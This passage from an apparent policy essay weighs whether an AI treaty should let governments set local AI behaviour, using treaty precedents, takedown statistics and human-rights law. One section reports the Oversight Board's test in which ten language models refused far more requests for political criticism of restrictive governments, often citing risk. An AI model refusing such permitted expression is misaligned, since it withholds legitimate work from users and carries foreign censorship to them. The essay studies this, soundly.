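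A behavior-setting right is more like payment in this respect, because it gives a government influence over a model somebody else built but doesn't preserve its ability to build one. If the frontier keeps advancing while the other members stand still, as in the Forethought plan, a state that trades its program for the right may find a few years later that the founders can withdraw the right without losing much. Under a general halt, the gap would stay roughly constant, so the founders' promise would be easier to believe.

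Timing creates another difficulty. *Give peace a (second) chance* (Bas and Coe, 2018) models deals to stop a state from pursuing nuclear weapons. It finds that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would occur without one. A deal is most likely early, when the program is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes the program is close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects a late offer will refuse an early one and keep building. Bas and Coe report that the history of nuclear deals supports these predictions.

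A rich autocracy could apply the same strategy to AI. If it built more data centers and its loss from giving up frontier AI rose from 7 to 10, the right would no longer be enough to get it to join, and negotiators would have to offer something more. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes governments bargaining this way with nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb without having built one. Negotiating terms state by state would increase the temptation to do this, while granting every member the right on identical terms would reduce it, because building more data centers wouldn't earn a state better terms.

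Individual bargaining does have the advantage of avoiding windfalls. Verdier argues in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that the superpowers could combine a general treaty with bilateral deals to get the best mix of threats and bribes. In the example, a side deal could give the right to the rich autocracy but not the poor one. Only one authoritarian government would then control its country's chatbots under the treaty, but other governments would learn that computing power wins concessions.

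The state with a frontier program would lose 20 by stopping it, far more than the right could offset. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that a state asked to give up an advanced AI program may want not only benefits but also a share of power, such as control rights over the most advanced models. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, council seats give the United States and China that share. The draft also binds both countries, so each would lose less relative to the other by stopping. The right to set local AI behavior plays almost no part in that bargain.

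### Eligibility rules and a narrower right

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) treats membership as one of the features that states choose when they design an institution. Negotiators could decide separately who may join the treaty and who may use the right. It is easier to be strict about who may use the right, because an authoritarian state without it can still promise not to build frontier AI.

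They could also narrow the right itself, for instance with an exception for true information about public officials. Suppose that such a right is worth 1 unit to each of the six states. The different offers then lead to these results:

| Offer | Members | States using the right |
|---|---|---|
| No right | Poor autocracy, small democracy | None |
| Full right for everyone | Those two, rich autocracy, partly free state | All four |
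| Full right or 3 units of access | Those four and the capable democracy | The two autocracies |
| Full right, closed to autocracies | Poor autocracy, small democracy, partly free state | Small democracy, partly free state |
| Narrow right for everyone | Poor autocracy, small democracy, partly free state | All three |
| 3 units of access, no right | All except the autocracy with a frontier program | None |

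Denying autocracies the right and narrowing it for everyone produce the same membership, without the rich autocracy. But denying it to autocracies requires someone to classify governments. Many states would refuse to let an American organization's ratings decide their treaty rights, and a body chosen by the members would face pressure to reclassify powerful members. Also, if the partly free state later became authoritarian and lost the right, its remaining benefits of 5 would be less than its cost of 6, so it would have a reason to leave the treaty.

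A narrower right applies to everyone equally and still works after a change of government. It also restrains elected politicians who want chatbots to flatter them, which an eligibility rule does not. But someone must decide whether each national rule falls within the limits, and a government can describe a ban on criticism as protection against defamation. The partly free state in the example gains just enough from the treaty to join, so even a slightly weaker right would keep it out.

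Keeping the rich autocracy out has a price that depends on its computing power. Suppose its absence raises the probability that the treaty fails by *q*, that failure would do harm *L*, and that the right would do extra harm *h* to the people under that government. Leaving the state outside is the better choice only if

*h* > *q* × *L*

If superintelligence could cause human extinction, as Scher and colleagues think, *L* is so large that even a *q* of one percent would outweigh a great deal of censorship. But if the excluded state has few chips, *q* may be close to zero, and the critic has the better argument.

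This arithmetic would justify almost any concession to almost any government with enough chips, and governments would learn to acquire chips to win concessions. It also holds only if the right is the only way to bring the state in. Money, security guarantees or more access might make up the 2 units by which the rich autocracy in the example falls short. Negotiators should find out what they would have to give up to provide those before they offer control over speech.

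Excluding authoritarian governments also might not help the people critics want to protect. A rich autocracy outside the treaty could train its own model to follow the official line, and it would not be bound by any limits negotiators might attach to the right.

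## Who took up similar powers in earlier treaties and takedown systems

The six states in the joining example were imaginary, and the closest real evidence for testing Premise 3 comes from treaties that only partly resemble the offer. Lists of signatories show which governments accepted these treaties, but not which would have stayed out without the disputed clauses.

### The Dubai regulations of 2012

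In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, brought governments to Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone and data traffic. The revised text, ITU's *International Telecommunication Regulations*, has one article on network security and another on unsolicited bulk messages, or spam. American delegates disliked the spam article because a government has to inspect a message's content to identify it as spam, and might then suppress other kinds of messages. eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* attributes the walkout to wording, added late in the talks, that would have extended the treaty to the internet.

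The treaty gave governments less than one would expect from the dispute over it. Its first article excludes the content of communications. The preamble recognizes "the sovereign right of each State to regulate its telecommunications" (ITU, *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications*, 2012), but the 1988 treaty already contained almost the same words. A government that wanted to censor gained at most some diplomatic backing. The Internet Governance Project's *ITU Phobia* (2012) argues that if Washington had really feared a takeover of the internet, it should have blocked the revision or refused to take part.

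The ITU lists 89 signatories. The 55 refusals usually reported alongside them may include governments that only wanted more time, because 55 is the number left over from the 144 states that STL Partners, a consultancy, counted as present and eligible to vote. Delegates' announcements in the hall were not a reliable guide to who signed, either. LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012) names Egypt and Qatar among the delegations that warned they would be unable to sign, but both are on the ITU's list.

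The split followed regime type closely. London School of Economics figures based on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index show that about 9 percent of full democracies signed, compared with 51 percent of flawed democracies, 82 percent of hybrid regimes and 91 percent of authoritarian regimes. Even so, authoritarian governments were a minority of the signatories. Freedom House's *Map of Freedom* (2013) rated 31 of the 89 Not Free, 34 Partly Free and 24 Free.

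Some of the apparent effect of regime type is due to region. No European Union member signed, but EU governments usually coordinate in such negotiations, so their 27 refusals are closer to a single decision. In Africa, democracies such as Botswana, Ghana, Senegal and South Africa signed along with their less democratic neighbors. Most Latin American countries also signed, although the great majority had no record of isolating their part of the internet, according to LSE Network Economy Forum's *Beyond Dubai*. The region's two full democracies, Uruguay and Costa Rica, took opposite sides.

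Some states also had a financial reason to sign, unrelated to censorship. The treaty also covers how telephone companies charge each other for international traffic, which mattered to poor states whose national operators earned foreign currency from incoming calls. STL Partners describes the signatories as mainly developing countries.

Signing or refusing also changed very little at home. ITU explained afterwards that countries outside the new treaty would stay under the 1988 one, which would also govern their dealings with countries inside it. A government could therefore sign to please its neighbors or refuse in order to please Washington. An AI treaty that required a capable state to give up an industry would attract fewer such gestures.

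Some governments could have gone either way. *Tipping the Scale* (Morgus, 2014) looked for these "swing states", and New America's *Visualizing Swing States in the Global Internet Governance Debate* mapped 30 of them. The selection drew on how each had acted in Dubai and on its membership of groups such as the EU and the Freedom Online Coalition, whose governments promote internet freedom. In the Dubai dispute, these states are the closest match to governments that a particular clause might have persuaded to join. The choices of China and Sweden are little evidence of what such a clause could achieve, because neither was ever in doubt.

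### The cybercrime convention of 2024

Russia led the push for the second treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024, and it will take effect once 40 states have ratified it (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo 2025, *From Budapest to Hanoi*). It opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025.

Members of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime must give their authorities powers to search, seize and intercept electronic data. They must also help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, even if it has nothing to do with computers. Thailand signed in Hanoi, and its law against insulting the king meets that threshold, so its police could ask another member for a critic's messages. The other member could refuse if the request discriminated on grounds such as religion or political opinion.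 Human rights groups and technology companies doubt that such safeguards will be enough, according to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*.

Russia, China, Iran and India also wanted the convention to cover many more offenses, including speech that a government considers extremist or a threat to national security. They failed, largely because a coalition of democracies shaped the final text. Signing the convention therefore means accepting surveillance powers and police cooperation but not an international right to censor, so the convention is a weak test of who would want that right.

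By 23 November 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed 96 signatories, including Palestine and the EU. The table sorts the other 94, and the Dubai signatories, by Freedom House rating, using the 2013 ratings for Dubai and those in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* for the convention. Each percentage is a share of all countries in that rating group, including those that did not attend.

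| Regime group | Dubai regulations, December 2012 | Cybercrime convention, Hanoi ceremony, October 2025 | Cybercrime convention, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 24 of 90 (27%) | 25 of 88 (28%) | 39 of 88 (44%) |
| Partly Free | 34 of 58 (59%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 19 of 48 (40%) |
| Not Free | 31 of 47 (66%) | 31 of 59 (53%) | 36 of 59 (61%) |

Authoritarian states were more likely than democracies to sign each treaty, but they did not make up most of the signatories of either. Both treaties fit Premise 3 if "mostly authoritarian" means that authoritarian states are overrepresented, but not if it means that they are more than half the members.

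The gap between Not Free and Free states narrowed from 24 percentage points at the Hanoi ceremony to 17 points 13 months later. Of the 24 states that signed after the ceremony, 14 were Free, including Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway. Just Security had reported that some of the absentees in Hanoi still had domestic reviews to finish. An AI treaty could likewise appear to attract mainly autocracies in its first week merely because democracies take longer to decide.

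### Why the signatories signed

At least eleven governments that stayed out of the Dubai regulations have signed the cybercrime convention: Britain, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, India, the Netherlands, Peru, Poland and Sweden. Most of them are still democracies, so regime type can't explain the change. The convention offered them help they wanted with criminal investigations, and it included safeguards that their own negotiators had worked on.

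The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime also cites police cooperation and technical training as attractions, and notes that ten Latin American signatories come from across the political spectrum. The Council of Europe's older Budapest Convention provides for similar cooperation and had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Thirty-two of the countries that signed in Hanoi belong to the Budapest Convention. Most of the others gain a channel for obtaining evidence that they lacked, so the new convention is more useful to them, whatever they think of free speech.

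Alliances and enmities also affect which governments sign. Ukraine signed the Dubai regulations in 2012 but stayed out of the cybercrime negotiations, which many observers regarded as a Russian project. Freedom House rated Ukraine Partly Free in both periods, but Russia had invaded it by the time of the negotiations. Australia and Britain signed the cybercrime convention partly to influence how governments apply it, a motive that has little to do with its contents. The United States has not signed, and The Record reports that it is still reviewing the text.

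Democracies have also objected partly to the forum. *Authoritarian multilateralism in the global cyber regime complex* describes a 25-year effort by authoritarian states, often opposed by major democracies, to bring cybersecurity under multilateral rules. A democracy that distrusts a treaty because Russia proposed it might accept the same clause in one proposed by the United States. The AI treaty drafts discussed so far come mostly from Western researchers, so the lists from Dubai and Hanoi may understate how many democracies would join.

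Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the convention. All three are rated Not Free, but three states are too few to support a conclusion, especially since governments that need their parliament's consent usually take longer to ratify.

States can already adapt a treaty to local values through reservations. Qatar declared that it would not be bound by the convention's articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, because they conflict with sharia, its national law and its cultural values. Vietnam declared that it would apply the convention in line with its constitution and domestic law. An AI treaty that allowed reservations could give governments part of the right to set local AI behavior, even if its text never mentioned that right. Democracies use reservations too. When the United States ratified the International Covenant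 on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it refused to accept any duty to restrict speech under the article against war propaganda and incitement to hatred.

### The proposed protocol on speech

Governments may add a protocol to the UN cybercrime convention, and the proposals for it already offer a closer test. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China has proposed criminalizing the intentional spread of false information with AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and offenses involving historical content. It would also allow states to punish any other intentional unlawful act that uses information technology and causes substantial harm.

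Democracies have made narrower requests. Brazil raised online violence against women and children. The EU wants clearly defined offenses specific to computers, and Britain wants proof that no existing agreement, including the convention, covers the problem. Norway and New Zealand have urged similar restraint.

These proposals are better evidence of demand for control over content than signatures are, because a government can sign a long treaty for the sake of one article but has to decide for itself what to propose. They fit the objection well, since the broadest demands come from two authoritarian states, while the democratic proposals resemble the rules against identifiable harm that followed the Grok scandal. But only a few governments have made proposals, and China and Russia often lead such efforts, so their drafts may not represent what Rwanda or Kuwait wants. India's earlier support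 for speech offenses also shows that interest in such control extends beyond the Not Free group.

A UN meeting in January 2027 is due to consider whether to negotiate the protocol, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). If states adopt a protocol that contains speech offenses, and joining is optional, its membership would be the best record yet of which states accept a treaty to get control over speech.

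### Dictatorships and the torture convention

Authoritarian governments also join treaties that offer them no new power. The UN's 1984 Convention against Torture forbids a tool of repression, yet many dictatorships that torture have joined it.

In *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), James Vreeland examined why dictatorships that tortured more were also more likely to join the UN Convention Against Torture. He statistically compared dictatorships that allow several political parties with those that allow one or none, and found that the multiparty dictatorships both tortured more and were more likely to join. He attributes both to limited political competition. In his account, people who have an opposition party to join are more likely to challenge the ruler, which gives the security forces more occasion to torture them. Opposition parties can also press the ruler for concessions,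 and signing a treaty is an easy one to make.

The weak point is how torture is measured. Scores rely on published human rights reports, and a country with opposition parties may have more people able to report abuse. A closed one-party state could therefore torture just as much and get a better score.

James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, give a darker explanation. The convention exposes torturers to prosecution, which a ruler mainly risks after losing power. A ruler who signs and goes on torturing has made defeat more dangerous for himself, so his opponents can infer that he will fight hard to stay. Their formal model predicts that heavy torturers will sign more often, face less opposition afterwards and last longer in office, and they find support for these predictions in data on authoritarian regimes. But a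 ruler who was already secure might sign without much thought and also last longer, in which case signing signaled nothing. Prosecutions of former rulers were also rare when many of these governments signed, so it isn't clear that signing added much risk.

In both explanations, a dictator joins because of politics at home, not because he wants what the treaty provides. An autocrat might also sign an AI treaty to appear respectable or to satisfy a faction, and someone counting members by regime type would wrongly conclude that the right to set local AI behavior had drawn him in. Vreeland's result also suggests that "authoritarian" is too broad a category for predicting who joins a treaty. A dictatorship that tolerates an opposition faces different pressures from a one-party state, and it may have more use for a chatbot that flatters the ruler before an election.

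### Do treaties change their members or select them?

Whether it matters who joins a treaty depends partly on whether joining changes what a state does. Political scientists have debated this using evidence from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade.

Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used many years of data to compare members that had accepted the article with members that had not. Those that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she controlled for economic conditions. She concluded that the promise itself restrained governments, largely because breaking it would damage their reputation.

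Jana von Stein (2005) replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the governments making the promise were those already prepared to keep it. The IMF encouraged members to remove restrictions before accepting the article, so later compliance might show only that the screening had worked. Once her statistical model accounted for unmeasured reasons for joining that could also affect later behavior, the promise had little effect of its own.

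That same year, Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that von Stein's model depended on strong assumptions about those unmeasured reasons. They matched states that had accepted the article with similar states that had not, and again found a substantial effect, close to Simmons's original one. They also pointed out that a treaty can select willing states and still restrain them after they join. However, matching can only pair states on measured characteristics, which do not include a government's private intentions.

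For an AI treaty, the disagreement affects how much negotiators would gain by granting the right. If treaties mainly attract governments that would have complied anyway, most governments that accept the right in exchange for renouncing frontier AI never seriously meant to build it, and negotiators would have conceded control over speech for very little. If treaties also restrain their members, bringing in a reluctant state with many chips is worth much more, even an authoritarian one. The IMF evidence can't settle which is likelier, because currency restrictions are easy to observe and a government can reverse them within weeks, whereas a secret training run is harder to detect and could do lasting damage.

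### Nuclear aid and weapons programs

The nuclear bargain is a closer parallel because it offered states a benefit in return for restraint. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a technical cooperation program that helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) examines whether countries that received this help later sought nuclear weapons.

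They used data on the agency's projects from roughly 1970 to 2000, and separated aid for the nuclear fuel cycle from aid for purposes such as medicine and farming. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, and some of its steps also produce material for bombs. States that received fuel-cycle aid were more likely to have weapons programs.

Cause may run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle. Fewer than two dozen states have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so a few cases can change the estimate. India and Pakistan could also receive the aid as members of the IAEA without joining the NPT, so it was never purely a reward for renouncing weapons.

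Reverse causation weakens the claim that aid leads to bombs, but it supports the critic of the behavior-setting right. If governments that wanted weapons asked for fuel-cycle aid more than others did, the offer led to adverse selection. This is the strongest evidence considered here for Premise 3.

In the nuclear case, the worrying requests were for fuel-cycle aid, which has a military use, while requests for radiotherapy equipment caused little alarm. Similarly, demand for a right to set local AI behavior would probably be a concern mainly when countries wanted the severe forms of that right. However, fuel-cycle aid could help a state break its promise not to build weapons, whereas censoring a foreign chatbot brings a state no closer to frontier AI unless its engineers gain access to the model in the process.

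### Government requests to Google

A government decides only once whether to sign a treaty, but it can ask an internet company to remove content as often as it likes. Google has published figures on such requests since 2010. These are useful because Google sells much the same services almost everywhere, so governments of every type have been able to ask it for the same thing. But a request takes almost no effort, so the figures can't show what any government would give up for the power to have content removed.

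Surfshark (2023), a company that sells privacy software, counted about 355,000 takedown requests in Google's figures for 2013 to 2022. Russia sent roughly 215,000 of them, or 61 percent. South Korea came second with about 27,000 and India third with nearly 20,000, followed by Turkey, Brazil and the United States.

Half of these six governments are democratic. In 2022 Freedom House rated South Korea, Brazil and the United States Free, India Partly Free, and Russia and Turkey Not Free. India was rated Free and Turkey Partly Free at the start of the decade, so some of their requests date from years when they had better ratings. By number of requests, the group looks overwhelmingly authoritarian, but almost entirely because Russia made so many. Excluding Russia's requests leaves 140,000, of which South Korea made about 19 percent.

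The reasons governments gave differed more clearly by regime. Russia most often cited national security. South Korea mainly cited privacy and security, a category that includes sexual images posted without consent. India, Turkey, Brazil and the United States often cited defamation, and Brazil also sent many requests under its election law. Many of the requests from democracies therefore concerned harm to identifiable people, as they did in the Grok cases.

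The "defamation" label can mislead, though, because Google counts court orders as government requests, including orders that a private person has won against somebody else. The category can include both a dentist who gets a false review removed and a president who gets a true article removed. A researcher would have to read the individual requests to tell them apart, and Google describes only some of them.

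Population also distorts the ranking. Russia sent about 1,500 requests per million inhabitants over the decade, South Korea about 520 and India about 14. South Korea, a democracy, therefore sent some 36 times as many requests per person as India, even though many South Koreans use a domestic search engine, Naver, instead of Google.

Legal procedure also affects how many removal requests a government is recorded as making. Russian law requires search engines to hide pages that the state has already blocked, so one decision to ban a site can lead to further requests about search results. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint from any user. Those removals don't appear among the German government's requests, even though the law required them.

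The harshest censors can be almost absent from the figures. Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010, and China blocks most of the company's services, so Beijing has little reason to ask it for anything. Predicting interest in the behavior-setting right from requests that AI companies receive would have the same problem, because a government that has blocked ChatGPT would send OpenAI no requests.

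A count of requests also measures pressure on a company's staff poorly. In September 2021, as Russia's parliamentary election began, Google removed a voting guide by the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its app store. News reports at the time said Russian officials had threatened to prosecute the company's local employees. In Google's statistics, a demand like that can count the same as a request to delete a single insulting comment.

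## Whether granting the right would legitimize repression

Russian officials had no treaty to cite when they pressed Google to remove Navalny's voting guide. Premise 5 of the objection is that a treaty would give such demands international approval, and that this approval would itself be a harm.

The premise that granting the right would legitimize repression combines three claims. The first is that the grant would make censorship legal under international law. The second is that it would make censorship seem rightful to people who might otherwise resist it. The third is that states granting the right would be complicit in how governments used it. Each claim needs its own test, because a treaty clause with no legal effect could still persuade a nervous company to comply, and a state can be complicit in censorship that everyone knows is unlawful.

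### What Article 19 allows

The main legal obstacle to censorship is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with 175 parties. The article protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, in any medium and across borders. The fullest guide to it is *General comment No. 34* (2011) by the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who monitor the Covenant. The Committee's general comments are the leading guidance on what the treaty means, according to McGonagle's *Human Rights Committee* (2011), but they do not bind states. *General comment No. 34* predates chatbots, but it covers internet-based expression and search engines, so it very probably extends to a chatbot's answers.

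A government may restrict expression only if the restriction passes three tests:

- A law must provide for it. The law has to be public and precise, and it can't give officials unlimited discretion.
- It must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- It must be necessary and proportionate. The government has to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and a specific threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that works.

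A secret instruction to a developer fails the first test, whatever it contains. A ban on criticizing a ruler fails the third, because the Committee considers heads of state legitimate targets of criticism. The Committee also says governments may not stop a website or similar system from publishing material just because it criticizes them. A rule against sexual images of children would easily pass every test.

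A requirement that chatbots write good Estonian doesn't restrict expression, but some language rules restrict it too much. In a Canadian case, the Committee found that a ban on commercial advertising in one language was not necessary to protect speakers of another. By the same reasoning, Estonia could demand competent Estonian but probably could not forbid chatbots to answer in Russian.

Rules about history are harder to judge. In 1996 the Committee accepted France's conviction of the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson because his statements could encourage antisemitism. It later said in a general comment that the Covenant does not permit general bans on mistaken opinions about the past. The Committee would therefore probably accept a German rule aimed at incitement, but it would reject a rule that forbade every chatbot to question the official national history.

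Article 19 protects less against an official line, since governments are free to speak for themselves. But it allows no exceptions to the right to hold opinions without interference, which the Committee says prohibits any effort to coerce opinion. It is unsettled whether secretly telling an AI to praise the ruling party is coercion, because the user remains free to disagree.

### Whether a later treaty could override it

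The treaty could stop Washington from obstructing Vietnamese rules while Article 19 continued to forbid some of them, so a right that Vietnam holds against the United States would not automatically permit silencing people in Vietnam. Lawyers would have good reason to read the clause this way, because in 2006 a study group of the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, concluded that when several rules bear on one issue, interpreters should make them compatible as far as possible.

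Negotiators could rule out that reading by writing into the AI treaty that states may suppress criticism regardless of the Covenant. Two ordinary principles would then favor the AI treaty. A specific rule usually prevails over a general one, and under Article 30 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a later treaty usually prevails over an earlier one on the same subject between states that belong to both.

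But the study group recognized exceptions, under which a general rule may prevail if the specific one would frustrate the general rule's purpose or harm third parties who benefit from it. Both exceptions seem to apply, because the Covenant exists to protect people who would have no part in the AI treaty. When North Korea tried to withdraw from the Covenant in 1997, the Human Rights Committee similarly held that the rights belong to the people living in a state's territory. But lawyers disagree about whether human rights treaties are special or follow the ordinary rules, as Olivier De Schutter explains in a textbook on international human rights law.

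An explicit override would probably not be void from the start. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that no agreement can set aside, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. The Commission's 2022 list of such norms does not include freedom of expression.

The claim about lawfulness is therefore weak if the clause is vague and stronger if it explicitly overrides human rights obligations. Negotiators could avoid such an override by adding a single sentence. The UN cybercrime convention contains such a sentence, which provides that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression. Iran asked negotiators to delete it and lost the vote by a wide margin.

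Some of the governments that most worry critics are outside the Covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have not joined. Article 19 doesn't bind these governments, so the AI treaty could not remove its protection from their citizens. Turkey ratified the Covenant in 2003, but *Wikimedia v. Turkey Amicus* (2020), a brief submitted in a case over website blocking, cites evidence that Turkey's restrictions went well beyond what human rights law permits. In a country like Turkey, an override would take away a legal argument against censorship more than any effective protection from it.

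### Whether recognition makes repression cheaper

International approval could also help a censor without changing the law. If other states recognized the government's authority over AI behavior, companies would have weaker grounds for refusing its demands, and the government would get compliance with less effort and less public anger. The evidence for this sequence is uneven.

In some settings, recognition can change what the public accepts. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter (2004) found that during international crises, American presidents' approval ratings rose by as much as nine points more when the UN Security Council supported the president's action. However, American opinion about military force is a poor guide to Thai opinion about censorship. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) says that earlier debates about internet sovereignty gave authoritarian governments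 a vocabulary for legitimizing censorship, but it doesn't measure whether anyone found the vocabulary persuasive.

Research on regional organizations comes closer to the question. Maria Debre's *Clubs of Autocrats* (2022) finds that authoritarian regimes tend to last longer when they belong to regional organizations with more authoritarian members. These organizations can send friendly election observers, lend money and help members' police cooperate. In the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, for example, China, Russia and several Central Asian states agreed to fight "separatism" and "extremism", terms broad enough to cover peaceful opponents. But secure regimes may be better at founding and joining such organizations. Money and police cooperation also help rulers directly, so we can't tell from Debre's result how much other members' approval contributes.

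The closest precedent is probably Security Council Resolution 1373, adopted less than three weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It required every state to criminalize terrorism but did not define the word. By 2012 Human Rights Watch had counted more than 140 countries that had passed or revised counterterrorism laws, many broad enough to use against dissidents. Governments could tell critics that these laws fulfilled an international duty. The Council did not tell states until 2003 that the measures had to comply with human rights law. Governments would have passed many of these laws after the attacks anyway, and an order from the Council is a better excuse than a treaty that only permits something. Still, the resolution shows how a vague security measure can help governments justify silencing opponents.

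The effect on companies would depend on how willing they are to resist government orders. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies facing conflicting requirements should look for ways to honor international standards. A developer can therefore object that an order violates the government's own commitments. That objection would carry less weight if the developer's home country had signed a treaty recognizing that government's authority over AI behavior.

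In April 2017 Turkey blocked Wikipedia over articles that linked the Turkish state to jihadist groups in Syria. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, refused to remove them. Turkey restored access in January 2020, after its Constitutional Court found that the block violated freedom of expression. If Turkey had held a recognized right over the content, the foundation would have had a weaker case and less reason to refuse. But companies often comply without any treaty, as Google did in Russia, so recognizing the right would mainly affect the few that resist.

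It's also unclear that recognition would make repression easier. Two studies of China suggest that censorship causes a government the least trouble when people barely notice it. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) found that the sudden blocking of Instagram in 2014 led millions of users to install software for evading censorship, and many then visited blocked political pages for the first time. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and found that most didn't look for sensitive news until the researchers encouraged them to.

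A very good chatbot that avoids a few subjects would thus suit a censor well, because users would have little reason to leave it. A treaty could help the government by keeping such a chatbot available in the country, even if nobody thought the censorship was more legitimate as a result. The claim that the right would make repression seem legitimate is therefore plausible for rules that require companies to suppress criticism, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. It is a weak objection to rules on language or emergency numbers, because nobody resists those.

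### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

Models already seem to reflect some restrictive speech laws, even for users in countries where those laws don't apply. The evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The Board is an independent panel that reviews content decisions by Meta, which funds it through a trust. It tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and says Meta had no role in the research.

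The Board chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It compared them with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In March 2026 researchers sent the models requests in English from an Australian internet address. They asked about four targets in each jurisdiction: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. Two prompts asked for critical material in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify or satirize violence.

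The researchers repeated each request five times and got 13,524 usable answers out of a possible 14,000. An automated classifier labeled each answer as refusing or complying, and agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a test sample. A flyer that praised its target or treated it neutrally counted as a refusal.

The models refused 34 percent of requests for critical material about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. For China the figure was 45 percent, as AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent* notes. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

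The gap appeared in only some kinds of political request. Models refused to give an opinion 41 percent of the time for both permissive and restrictive governments, and refused nearly all requests involving violence. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, so they weren't simply biased toward autocrats. But they were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. In 57 percent of those answers the explanation mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent of similar answers about permissive governments.

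The Oversight Board could not establish the cause. Models may have learned caution from their training data or in post-training, or developers may have restricted them deliberately. Some refusals cited a law, such as Thailand's ban on insulting the king, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is not reliable evidence. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protection of speech, which counts against any purely legal explanation.

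The test also covered only ten jurisdictions, which the Board did not choose at random, and it didn't examine consumer chatbots or questions in local languages. Developers have since released newer models. The results are good evidence that a gap existed in March 2026, but not that any government ordered it.

A defender of the behavior-setting right could cite the test as evidence that foreign censorship already occurs without the right. Someone in Brisbane who asks an AI for a flyer against the Chinese government may already get a refusal, with no public rule to challenge. A right limited to each state's territory might let developers apply a Thai rule in Thailand and answer users elsewhere freely.

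To a critic, the same result shows that a restriction is hard to confine to one country. If developers had to train models to follow dozens of national rules, the models could also start refusing requests from users elsewhere. Governments that gained more control over published answers would also affect the text used to train later models.

Which of them is right depends partly on the cause of the refusals, which the Board couldn't find. If developers are cautious because they don't know which laws apply to whom, clear territorial rules could help. If the caution comes from training data, a filter for Thailand would add a restriction there without changing the refusals in Australia.

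### Whether the grantors would be complicit

Thomas Pogge's *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) argues that states share responsibility for the harm done by rules they maintain together. In his main examples, international practice lets anyone who holds effective power in a country sell its natural resources and borrow money that later governments have to repay.

Pogge compares the first privilege with a robbery. A gang that overpowers a warehouse's guards can sell the goods inside, but the buyer doesn't become their lawful owner. Yet buyers everywhere treat the sale as valid when a junta seizes power and sells the country's oil. Pogge concludes that this rule rewards coups and funds repression. A right to set AI behavior that belonged to "the state" would also pass to whoever took power, so the leaders of a coup could decide what the country's chatbots told people about the coup.

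Mathias Risse replied in 2005 that the global order has also brought poor people enormous gains, so whether it harms them depends on what it is compared with. The same is true of the treaty. People in Vietnam might lose little relative to having no treaty, because their government already claims authority over chatbots, and they might gain reliable access to a better model. But Pogge would compare the treaty with a feasible alternative that did less harm, such as one that offered money or access instead of the right. By that standard, those who grant the right are responsible for any censorship they could have avoided supporting.

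Leif Wenar makes a related argument about trade in *Blood Oil* (2016). He holds that a country's resources belong to its people, and cites Article 1 of the Covenant, which says peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth. A government can sell its country's oil on the people's behalf only if they can find out about the sale and oppose it without grave danger. Where they can't, he says, foreign buyers are receiving stolen goods, and he wants democracies to stop buying.

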